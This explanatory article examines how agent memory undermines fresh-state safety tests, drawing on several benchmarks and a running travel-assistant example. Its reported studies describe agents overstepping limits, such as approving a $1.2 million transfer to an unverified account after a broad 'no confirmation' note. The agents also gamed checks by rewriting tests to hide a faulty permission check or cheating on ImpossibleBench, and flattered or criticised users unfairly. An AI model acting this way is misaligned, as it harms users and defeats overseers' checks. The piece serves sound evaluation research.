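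The researchers think that memories provide an innocent explanation for a harmful request. In one example, a user's memories of hiking lead the model to treat a request it should refuse as a question about campfires. To test this, they added conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble or loneliness, to some users' histories. With GPT-4o, harmful responses increased mainly for requests related to the added theme and stayed about the same or fell for unrelated requests.

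The increase also depended on the memory system. It was smallest with Mem0 for four of the five models, which Guo and colleagues attribute to Mem0's more abstract notes. But for GPT-4o it was smallest with A-Mem, even though they describe A-Mem's memories as detailed.

### A permission carried too far

The agents in *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) use newer models and write their own notes. In the first set of experiments, a user asks for a small coding chore, such as deleting a to-do file. When the agent asks for confirmation, the user tells it not to keep asking. The agent finishes the chore and writes a note for future sessions.

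A new session then loads the note and gives the agent a much higher-stakes task. A judge rated the stakes of the chores at 2 out of 10 and those of the later tasks at 9. The system prompt includes instructions to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had deleted some benchmark results and written a note that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a later session, the user asked it to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. It questioned the account in all ten runs without the note, but applied the configuration in all ten runs with it.

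The travel assistant could make the same mistake. If the employee told it in March not to ask before deleting a duplicate calendar entry, it might cancel a non-refundable room in July without asking. The developer's 200 trials before launch could not have revealed this, because the assistant's note of that instruction didn't exist yet.

In another set of experiments, the agent went through ten sessions, each with a software test that failed because it was out of date, although the code was correct. Updating the test was the right fix, and the agent kept a note of what it had learned. Liang and colleagues then gave it a correct test that failed because the code had a fault in a safeguard, such as a permission check that let unknown users delete things. The agent couldn't edit the code, so it should have left the test failing and reported the fault. Agents with notes often rewrote the test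 to accept the faulty result instead.

They also used ImpossibleBench, a set of software tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. An agent can pass those tests only by cheating.

| Model | Acted without asking, everyday tasks (no memory → note) | Hid a fault (no memory → note) | Change in cheating on ImpossibleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% → 79.0% | 11.0% → 78.0% | +4 points |
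| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% → 57.6% | 12.0% → 76.8% | +19 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9% → 39.1% | 3.2% → 82.3% | +16 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% → 16.1% | 5.0% → 41.2% | +45 points |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% → 4.8% | 0.0% → 5.3% | +1 point |

GPT-5.6, the only model from another company, hid 36% of the faults without memory and 96% with notes.

Liang and colleagues report that stronger Sonnet and Opus models cheat more with memory. Opus 4.8's rate on ImpossibleBench rose from 29% to 74%. But the rate for Fable 5, the strongest model, barely changed, from 18% to 19%. The pattern also depends partly on their choice to count runs that reached the 300-message limit as not cheating. Among finished runs, Fable 5's rate rose from 22% to 34%, while Opus 4.7's, which had little room to rise, went from 88% to 95%. In the first set of experiments, the newer Sonnet and Opus models changed less than the older ones. A better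 model may reduce one effect of memory and increase another, so a tester can't assume that an upgrade will solve the problem.

Some of the figures are also less certain than they look. Opus 4.8 hid 8.0% of the faults after five repair sessions, 41.2% after ten and 17.8% after fifteen. Each figure comes from only six separately written notes, so one or two unusual notes could have a large effect. Fable 5's low rate of hiding faults is partly due to a safety filter that ended many of its sessions. Excluding those sessions, its rate with notes is 8.7%.

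Memory can also push the same model in opposite directions. With notes from users who had asked for kindness after a painful event, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem 55% of the time, compared with 21% without memory. With notes from users who had complained that uncritical feedback had let them down, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. A fresh-state test gives one error rate for a model, but the deployed model may be too generous with one user and too harsh with another.

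*The Memory Trap* is an unreviewed preprint, and one of its four authors works at Anthropic, which makes five of the six models. The later tasks deliberately fall outside the situation that each note came from, so the results don't show how often the problem occurs in normal use. If w is the share of high-stakes requests for which a deployed agent has a misleading permission note, and d is how much the note raises the rate of unsafe actions, then

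deployed rate = fresh-state rate + w × d

assuming the other requests are unaffected. For Sonnet 4.6 on everyday tasks, d is about 78.6 percentage points. Even if w were only 1%, the deployed rate would be about 1.1%, three times the fresh-state rate of 0.35%. Nobody has measured w, and it probably varies a lot between users.

### Misleading memory supplied by experimenters

Other experiments test how an agent handles bad memory, regardless of how it got there. In *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an agent answers questions on subjects such as health, finance and privacy. Its memory mixes correct entries with misleading ones that leave out a warning or treat one good outcome as a general rule. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both kinds of entry, and people then reviewed them.

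They ran three of their models on the same questions without memory. In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 27.3% of the questions without memory and 67.0% with it. Qwen3-32B went from 50.5% to 85.2%, and Qwen3-Next-80B from 42.6% to 84.2%. However, the experimenters chose how much misleading material to include and worded the questions persuasively. The results therefore show that models can be vulnerable to bad notes, but not that ordinary use produces such notes.

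The same caution applies to a second experiment by Shao and colleagues. They wrote 40 cases in which past actions had earned good feedback but would be wrong in the new situation. For instance, a customer-service agent might learn that refunds please customers and start offering them to people who haven't asked. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models repeated what had worked before, even though it harmed the user or the business. In the separate test of the coding agent, the agent distilled strategies from its own attempts.

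### Where memory did little harm

*MemEvoBench* also contains evidence against the third premise. In a second group of tests, agents use tools to carry out tasks such as sending emails, and their memory holds records of earlier tasks, some with mistakes. The memory made almost no difference to how often the agents acted unsafely. In the first round, Qwen3-32B acted unsafely in 78.3% of the tasks without memory and 77.1% with it, while Qwen3-Next-80B went from 77.1% to 78.3%. A fresh-state test would have measured roughly the right rate for both models.

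When Xie and colleagues stored the same material in A-Mem, the two agents' rates were 60.2% and 59.0%, lower than without memory. Perhaps A-Mem made the records of correctly completed tasks easier to use. In a fresh-state test, these agents would have looked more dangerous than they were with memory.

Hu and Ramachandran found that larger models could ignore an outdated note when the prompt also included current information from an authoritative source. They tested this on another 150 tasks. For example, a stored note listed a meeting in Room A, while a calendar in the prompt showed it in Room B. The outdated notes reduced the accuracy of the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, by 18 percentage points, but barely affected the models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

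That resistance disappeared when Hu and Ramachandran made the note more convincing, for example by giving it a newer date. At the most convincing level, the 8-billion-parameter model followed the outdated note every time, and its accuracy fell from 100% to zero. In a separate test, reliance on the note jumped once it was dated just one day later than the current information. The larger models read dates more accurately, which may be why a misleading date affected them more.

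The travel assistant would create such a note if it saved its own wrong answer about the £150 limit. Someone who tested it with only the original March note might conclude that outdated notes do no harm.

These results come from small models that chose from fixed options, and the calendar was only text in the prompt, so they don't show how a current large model would behave with a real calendar. But they suggest that whether an outdated note does harm depends on details a tester could easily leave out.

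A test can also make memory look harmless when its task gives the agent no reason to act on what it remembers. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) reports that three models each looked safe in all 40 runs when asked only to draft an email. When asked to send the email in an exploratory follow-up, they failed in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively.

### Is memory only more prompt text?

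A sceptic might say that these experiments aren't really about memory, because a stored note is just more text for the model to read. On this view, the experiments show that models respond to their prompts, which everybody already knew.

Part of this is well supported. Hu and Ramachandran presented models with the same wrong information as a memory, a document or an earlier message. The smallest model followed it 31% of the time as a memory, 62% as a document and 22% as a message. The largest model followed it less than 4% of the time in all three cases. Models were therefore not consistently more likely to follow the information when it was called a memory than when it was called a document.

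Even if memory is only prompt text, the argument against fresh-state tests still holds. It depends only on the deployed agent's prompt containing something that the test prompt lacked, which the sceptic accepts.

A stronger version of the objection is that any long addition might distract the model, whatever it contains. Length probably explains some of the results, but not all of them. After ten repair sessions, Liang and colleagues gave some agents their own notes and others the transcripts of the same sessions. Sonnet 5 hid 82.3% of the faults when it had its notes but only 0.8% when it had the transcripts, slightly less than without memory. The transcripts contained everything the agent had experienced, so the difference came from how the memory system had recorded it.

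In the experiments on asking permission, Liang and colleagues also gave the memory file an unrelated user profile of about 1,200 characters, on subjects such as gardening. Across eight comparisons, this changed the rate of unsafe actions by at most 5 percentage points. The effect of themes in Guo and colleagues' tests also suggests that content matters more than length.

Unlike with most prompt text, the tester doesn't know in advance what the agent's notes will contain. A judge rated 93% of the permission notes by Claude models as broader than the user's instruction. A tester who wrote "the user approved this deletion without confirmation" in place of the agent's note would be testing a more careful note than the agent would probably write. Reading the agent's notes isn't a sufficient check either, because notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79.1% of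 runs, compared with 86.0% for the broadest.

### The fresh state as a common basis

Fresh-state tests are worth keeping mainly because different teams can repeat them. If one team tests a model with a salesman's notes and another tests a rival model with a nurse's notes, nobody can tell whether the models or the notes caused a difference in results. Fresh-state tests also provide the no-memory baseline that the experiments above, such as the trigger-probe tests, use to measure the effect of memory.

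A fair comparison of agents without memory may not predict how they compare once they have it. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 all cheated on between 28% and 30% of ImpossibleBench runs, so a buyer would have had no reason to prefer one over another on this test. With notes, Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of runs, while Sonnet 4.6's rate rose by only a few percentage points. Some comparisons still hold when memory is added. Fable 5 had the lowest cheating rate both with and without it.

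Testers can also give agents a common starting point other than a fresh state. PS-Bench gives every memory system the same chat histories, so other teams can repeat the comparison. The systems will write different notes from those histories, but those differences are part of what a buyer wants to compare. To compare only the models, a tester could give each one the same notes. Liang and colleagues gave each model notes it had written itself, so their results combine differences in how models write notes with differences in how they use them.

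The developer could report a fresh-state result alongside a result obtained with a published history. If the two agree, she has some evidence that the fresh-state result still holds once the assistant has accumulated memory. If they differ, the fresh-state result still describes the assistant on its first day.

### Too many histories to test

Testers can sample the histories that users might create, just as they already sample possible requests, since there are too many of either to try them all.

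Suppose the developer draws 60 histories at random from the assistant's users, and none of them leads to a failure. The share of histories that would lead to one could still be as high as 4.9% (the 95% upper confidence limit, since 0.951^60 ≈ 0.05). This assumes a bad history causes a failure every time. If it does so only half the time, the limit roughly doubles, so it helps to run each history more than once. The limit also applies only to the requests she tested and to histories like those she drew.

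A random sample will often miss rare but dangerous notes, so she should also choose some histories deliberately, using the experiments as a guide. Permission notes from coding chores affected everyday tasks as much as coding tasks, so a permission test doesn't have to match each user's job. But in PS-Bench, the effect depended on whether the memories and the request concerned the same subject, so a test of financial advice should include users with money worries. These chosen histories can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

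The problem may be more manageable for a small firm. If 30 employees use the assistant, the developer can copy all 30 memory stores, with the employees' consent, and test the assistant with each one. The results will go out of date as the assistant writes new notes. Richard and colleagues recommend setting conditions in advance for when test evidence expires and making someone responsible for what remains uncertain. The developer might retest every month, and sooner if the assistant saves a note that gives it a new permission.

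The developer can also reduce the effect of some notes. Liang and colleagues suggest that the software around the model should ask the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action. If the booking program always requires the employee to confirm a cancellation, a note not to ask can't remove that step. She can then test the confirmation step without knowing what the assistant has written in its memory.

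## How reliability changes as sessions accumulate

Suppose a developer retests the travel assistant every month, and it answers 95% of her questions correctly in March but 60% in October. The assistant may have lost the notes, failed to find them or misread them, and each problem needs a different fix. She can't tell from the scores alone which one occurred. AgingBench, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, is designed to separate these causes. It measures accuracy, whereas the trigger-probe protocol measured safety violations.

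### How AgingBench builds and tests a history

A language model helped write a fixed library of facts and conversations for six kinds of assistant, one of which handles travel, shopping and email. A program assembles timelines from this library without calling a model, so the same settings always produce the same timeline, byte for byte. Each fact appears as a passing remark in a longer conversation. In the travel timelines, for example, the user mentions her usual car rental company.

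Because the program places every remark, it can work out the right answer at any point in the timeline. It tracks which remarks replace earlier ones, which ones must be combined to answer a question, and which ones concern other people and could be mistaken for facts about the user.

The main experiments use timelines of 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens. All the facts that never change arrive in the first eight sessions. At ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, the tester freezes the memory store and, as in the trigger-probe protocol, asks the same questions each time.

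AgingBench's answers are names or numbers, so a program can compare them with the answer key without a judge, allowing up to two extra words. In a check of the scoring, 0.26% of all answers were correct but marked wrong, and 0.04% were wrong but marked correct. A strong model that read the whole history answered 99% of the questions, so nearly all are answerable. The same model flagged 3.7% as ambiguous or faulty.

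### Four kinds of loss

Compression loss is the share of facts that have disappeared from the memory store by the last checkpoint:

compression = 1 − (facts still in the store) / (facts tested)

A compression loss occurs, for example, if the assistant rewrites its summary in May and drops the March remark that the employee needs a step-free room.

Interference loss is the fall in accuracy on facts that are still stored:

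interference = A(first) − A(last)

A is the accuracy at a checkpoint, counting only facts in the store at that time. The assistant might still have the employee's £200 limit in the store, along with notes on a dozen colleagues' limits, and wrongly answer with her manager's £250.

Revision loss is the share of changed facts for which the agent's answer at the last checkpoint is a version other than the current one. Answering £150 in July counts towards revision loss.

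Maintenance loss covers damage from a change to the agent itself, such as a new model taking over the notes. The tester runs the same timeline twice, once with the change and once without:

maintenance = K(without) − K(with)

K is the share of facts stored at the first checkpoint that are still stored at the last. The run without the change also loses some facts, so subtracting that loss leaves only the extra loss from the change.

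The benchmark checks whether a fact is "still in the store" by looking only for the name or number. In one timeline, a user says she is loyal to the cosmetics brand VelvetEssence. A model that kept its own notebook recorded VelvetEssence as her "preferred store". When asked for her favourite cosmetics brand, it named her neighbour's. The benchmark counts this as interference because VelvetEssence is still in the notebook, although the mistake began with a badly written note.

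### What the losses look like

This table shows average losses over 18 timelines, with gpt-6-luna writing the memory and answering the questions. In the maintenance column, gpt-4o-mini takes over writing the memory at session 30.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (raw log) | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
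| SimpleMem (extracted facts) | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Summarize (summary rewritten each session) | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Consolidating (latest session plus a summary) | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Self-managed (notebook the model edits) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

Naive RAG lost no facts, but its accuracy on facts that never changed fell from 99% to 62%. Each fact has 12 distractors, such as other people's car rental companies, and the search returns only a limited number of passages, so distractors can displace the right one. Accuracy also fell by 37 percentage points with the much older gpt-4o-mini, because a better model can't use a passage that the search doesn't return.

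These errors are hard to notice. With gpt-4o-mini, the reader rarely answered "I don't know" and increasingly gave somebody else's value. The instructions asked for only a name or number, though, which makes "I don't know" a less likely answer.

The interference figure in Consolidating means very little because the accuracy at the last checkpoint is based on about four facts. The experiment tested eight facts in each of 18 timelines, 144 in total, and 97% were gone by session 50.

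No memory system is best on all four measures, as Zhu and colleagues conclude, but the differences can be small. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the self-managed notebook had no loss above 0.04 and SimpleMem had none above 0.06. A developer with a recent model may already have a system that handles 50 sessions of this kind well.

The timelines are also much harsher than ordinary use. They pack the competing material of 200 sessions into 50, and each changing fact has 24 versions, whereas the employee's hotel limit changed once. In a separate test over 200 sessions, Naive RAG gave the current value 97% of the time when a fact had six versions and 32% of the time when it had 30. The revision loss of 0.54 is therefore useful for comparing systems, but it probably greatly overstates how often the travel assistant would use an old limit.

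The VelvetEssence timeline also shows how a summary can lose a fact it has held for months. At session 8, the line about the brand was 40% of the way through the 340-word summary. By session 30, the summary had grown to 1,255 words and the line was 93% of the way through. The summary then kept exceeding its word limit, so the software cut text from the end, and the brand disappeared before session 35. The agent had answered correctly at the first six checkpoints, and those answers gave no warning of the loss.

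### Replacing the model that writes the memory

In AgingBench's maintenance test, a new model takes over the memory store at session 30 and does all the later writing. The old model still answers the questions, so any difference from the paired run comes from how the new model handles the notes.

When gpt-4o-mini took over a notebook from gpt-6-luna, the notebook lost an extra 18% of the facts. When gpt-6-luna took over from gpt-4o-mini, the notebook kept 21% more. These results varied widely between timelines, and the 95% margin on the 18% is about ±12 percentage points. For Summarize, the loss of 0.24 has a margin of about ±0.25, so it could be due to chance. Raw logs and most extracted facts barely changed, because little of what was already there needed rewriting.

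Upgrading to a newer model can also harm memory. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a Consolidating memory from Haiku 4.5, the memory lost an extra 64% of the facts. Haiku 5.5 answered 97% of the fact questions correctly when it had the whole history, but it kept far fewer facts when it had to rewrite a short summary. This result comes from only 12 timelines.

Testing the new model from a fresh state wouldn't detect this problem, because the lost facts were in notes that the old model had written. Before an upgrade, the developer could copy the assistant's memory store, run the next 20 sessions with each model, and compare which old facts survive. A real upgrade usually replaces the reader too. The new reader might use the remaining notes better, but it can't recover a fact that the new writer has deleted.

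### Finding the stage that failed

AgingBench runs each question under three conditions to work out where an error arises. Two of them use an "oracle", a program that finds the relevant text using the answer key.

| Condition | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| P1, agent as built | Whatever the agent's own search finds in its own store |
| P2, oracle retrieval | Every item in the agent's store that contains the right answer or a rival |
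| P3, oracle context | Every remark in the original conversations that states the right answer or a rival |

The oracle doesn't mark which answer is right, so the reader still has to choose. If A1, A2 and A3 are the accuracies under the three conditions, the errors are

read error = A2 − A1

write error = A3 − A2

use error = 1 − A3

Suppose the travel assistant answers 50% of questions correctly as built, 70% with a perfect search of its notes, and 95% with the original remarks. The wrong answers then divide into a read error of 20 percentage points, a write error of 25 and a use error of 5. The developer would probably start with how the assistant writes its notes, then look at the search. The reader also writes the search queries, and poorly worded ones count towards the read error, so a new reader might raise accuracy by more than the 5 points of use error.

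In one case, the user's budget app, PennyTrack, works with ZephyrBank. Much later, the user mentions that Alex has an app called CoinWatch, which works with StarlingBank. When asked which banking service the user's own app works with, six of seven memory systems wrongly answered StarlingBank, for two different reasons.

Naive RAG's search found both banks but not the remark that CoinWatch belongs to Alex. With oracle retrieval, the reader answered correctly, so the error appears to come from the search. Mem0's store had a note about PennyTrack and another about where ZephyrBank is based, but nothing connecting them. Even with a perfect search of these notes, the reader answered incorrectly. It answered correctly only when given the original remarks, which suggests the error came from how Mem0 wrote its notes.

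Zhu and colleagues describe the results as a diagnosis that suggests which stage to repair, not "an exact causal decomposition". One reason is that the conditions replace the stages cumulatively. Suppose the assistant never saved the £200 limit, and its search would also have missed the note. It fails under P1 and P2 but succeeds under P3, so the whole failure counts as a write error. The assistant would still fail if the developer repaired only the writing, but the test can't show this because no condition combines perfect notes with the agent's own search.

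The stages also affect each other. Naive RAG's search found a passage that began "It integrates with a banking service", with no indication of what "it" was. Storing the app's name with the remark might have avoided the confusion, so changing what the system writes to memory could fix a problem diagnosed as a search failure.

The use error is also a lower bound, because P3 gives the reader only relevant remarks. With Mem0 at session 50, the use error was 0.02 on this clean evidence, but 0.20 when the experimenters mixed the same evidence into the reader's original context.

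Finally, the subtraction assumes that no oracle makes results worse. If A2 is clearly lower than A1, the read error is negative, and AgingBench reports an anomaly instead of an error rate. When the whole memory goes into the prompt, there is no search to replace, so P2 doesn't apply. In that case, an answer missing from the text counts as a write error, and an answer that is present but unused counts as a read error.

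### Direct questions and tasks

In most AgingBench questions, the user asks directly for the fact the agent has to remember, as in "Who is my current nutritionist?" The benchmark also has requests that depend on the same fact without asking for it, such as one to draft an email to "my current nutritionist" about changing a meal plan. The history and the right answer are the same, and the agent passes if its reply includes the nutritionist's name rather than a placeholder like "[name]". The experimenters kept a request only if a reader named the right person when it had all the relevant remarks.

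Accuracy was lower for requests than for direct questions across the memory systems and scenarios tested. For most systems that search their memory, the gap was present from the earliest sessions and grew as the history got longer. A request contains other details, so the agent has to work out what to look up. When a system put its whole memory in the prompt, the agent more often had the right name available but left it out of the email.

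Most failed replies still looked complete. They left a blank, omitted the name or used someone else's, and only a minority asked the user for the missing fact. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the score on direct questions as a rough upper limit on a deployed agent's reliability.

For the travel assistant, "What's my hotel limit?" is an easier test than "Book me a room in Leeds", which could lead it to search for Leeds and retrieve only notes about earlier trips that don't mention the limit. The developer should test both. If the assistant answers the question correctly but books a room over the limit, she knows the limit is in its store and can look at how it searches and acts during a booking.

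### State drift with all the evidence in the prompt

With gpt-6-luna, use errors on clean evidence were at most 0.03. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, found more failures on questions that require combining facts. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash LongMemEval's evidence-only histories and asked it 306 questions about dates, updated facts or facts spread over several sessions. It got 36 wrong, and search played no part in the failures.

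They looked for what they call state drift, in which an agent has the relevant facts in its prompt but acts on an outdated or incomplete version of them. Before labelling a failure as drift, a judge had to rule out other explanations, such as a wrongly formatted answer or a failure to admit that the history didn't contain the answer. As judges, DeepSeek's model labelled 23 of the 36 failures as drift and GPT-4o labelled 20. Both labelled the same 16 as drift, which is 44% of the failures (95% interval 30% to 60%) and about 5% of all the questions.

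The count of 16 is uncertain because the categories are hard to apply. The two judges agreed with a kappa of only 0.37. Two people also labelled 12 failures from several benchmarks. One found one case of drift and the other found three, while the judge had found six. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, but the difference suggests that the judges label too many failures as drift.

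State drift also includes errors other than using old values. Of the 16 confirmed cases, ten came from questions that combine several sessions and only two from questions about updated facts. In one case, a user has a 5-gallon fish tank, a new 20-gallon one and a 1-gallon one that she set up for a friend's child. She mentions the smallest tank once, in a question about plants, and talks about the largest at length. When asked how many tanks she has, including the one for the child, the model answers two. None of the facts had changed, so the model overlooked a tank rather than using outdated information.

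AgingBench shows a similar weakness when an answer depends on a whole series of changes. In the 200-session timelines, gpt-6-luna read the complete history and answered three questions about each changing fact.

| Number of versions | Current value | Previous value | Number of versions so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | 97% | 89% | 61% |
| 20 | 94% | 78% | 17% |
| 30 | 83% | 64% | 6% |

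The model usually found the latest value but became very bad at counting the changes. If the firm wants to know how often an employee's limit has changed, the software should keep a counter instead of having the model count the changes from its notes.

Fan and colleagues also built a benchmark of 234 conversations designed to cause state drift. Even with the full conversation as input, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered only 15% of the questions correctly and gave the wrong answer that the conversation was designed to produce 64% of the time. The conversations are meant to mislead models that rely on shortcuts, such as choosing the value mentioned most often, so these rates don't show how common drift is in ordinary use.

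Better instructions can prevent some of these errors. On 60 of the scenarios, with Mem0 as the memory system, the model reached 72% accuracy when told to write out each value's history before answering. It reached 57% when given a general instruction to extract relevant information, with the same word limit and the same text to read. The developer could try a similar instruction before replacing the assistant's memory system.

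### When earlier errors stay in place

AgingBench uses conversations written in advance, so what the agent says or does at a checkpoint has no effect on the next session, although errors in the memory store do carry over. If the travel assistant answers £150 at the July checkpoint, the August conversation continues as if the question had never been asked. In real use, the assistant might have booked the £140 room, and an August request to extend the booking would apply to the wrong hotel.

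A free-running evaluation leaves such errors in place. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one called PraxisMemBench. Its test set has 20 invented users with 25 sessions each, and one published example covers nearly a year. The agents use simulated applications for tasks such as booking travel, returning goods and paying bills. Both the memory store and the state of the applications carry over between sessions. The test software doesn't repair either after a failure, so if an agent returns the wrong order, that order is still missing in later sessions.

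Most of the tasks require the agent to remember both a fact about the user and a procedure for doing the task. In one, a user asks to move a pending order from her personal card to a suitable work account. The agent has to remember what her job involves to choose among three work cards, and follow her earlier instruction to check the order and the available cards before making the change.

A task session counts as a success if the agent scores at least 0.75 on each kind of memory the session needs, which is easier than completing the whole task correctly. In sessions that involved using tools, the agent succeeded 83.9% of the time when it was given the required memories and 22.4% of the time with Claude Code's built-in memory. Memory clearly matters a great deal here, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from new memory errors rather than earlier mistakes left in the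 applications.

Qin and colleagues also classified the memory failures of three systems. Early in the histories, 40.2% were access failures, meaning that the agent didn't retrieve a memory it needed. The other 59.8% were relation failures, in which the agent either had both the personal fact and the procedure but no clear link between them, or had a plausible memory that didn't apply. Late in the histories, relation failures made up 72.9%.

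That change doesn't by itself mean that relation failures became more frequent. If there are 40 access failures and 60 relation failures early on, and access failures later fall to 22, relation failures rise from 60% to 73% of the total even though their number stays the same. The later sessions also contain different tasks, which could cause a change over time, as with the growing number of sensitive emails in the Enron mailbox.

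The effect of a memory's age is also hard to isolate. An agent that read the conversation history directly scored 30 points lower when the evidence was more than a week old. But its prompt held at most 128,000 tokens, while the histories averaged about 664,000 in the runs that measured their length, so the software had removed much of the older material. The drop was 15 points for the MemOS memory system, which doesn't depend on fitting the history into the prompt.

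### What each design can attribute

Checkpoint tests make failures easier to explain because the questions and the history stay fixed, so a tester can change the search, the notes or the writing model and measure the effect. But they can't measure how much damage an error does later. An agent that rarely makes mistakes but can't recover from them could get the same score as one that corrects itself in the next session.

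A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference could be. Suppose the assistant fails 10% of requests when its records are correct and 50% once they contain a serious error. In each session there is a 5% chance that it introduces such an error, which it never corrects. The chance that its records are still correct at session n is 0.95^(n−1), so the expected failure rate is

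f(n) = 0.10 × 0.95^(n−1) + 0.50 × (1 − 0.95^(n−1))

At session 25, the failure rate is 38%. A test that restored correct records before each session would report 10% every time.

A free-running evaluation would measure the 38%, but it couldn't show whether the failures at session 25 came from one mistake in session 3 or from 20 separate ones. It would also make systems harder to compare. If one assistant cancels a hotel booking in April and another keeps it, the same request from the employee in May puts them in different situations. Early luck can affect the rest of a run, so a tester needs several runs from the beginning. Qin and colleagues report only one run of the test set for each memory system.

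The developer can combine the two designs. She could let the travel assistant run freely through six months of requests in a simulated booking system and save a snapshot after every session. If it books the wrong hotel in July, she copies the July snapshot twice and corrects the booking in one copy. She then runs both copies through the August and September requests several times. Any difference in their failure rates estimates the effect of the wrong booking on later sessions, for the same reason that AgingBench's paired runs isolate the effect of a new model. To find out why the assistant made the mistake, she can test the snapshot from before the July request under P1, P2 and P3.
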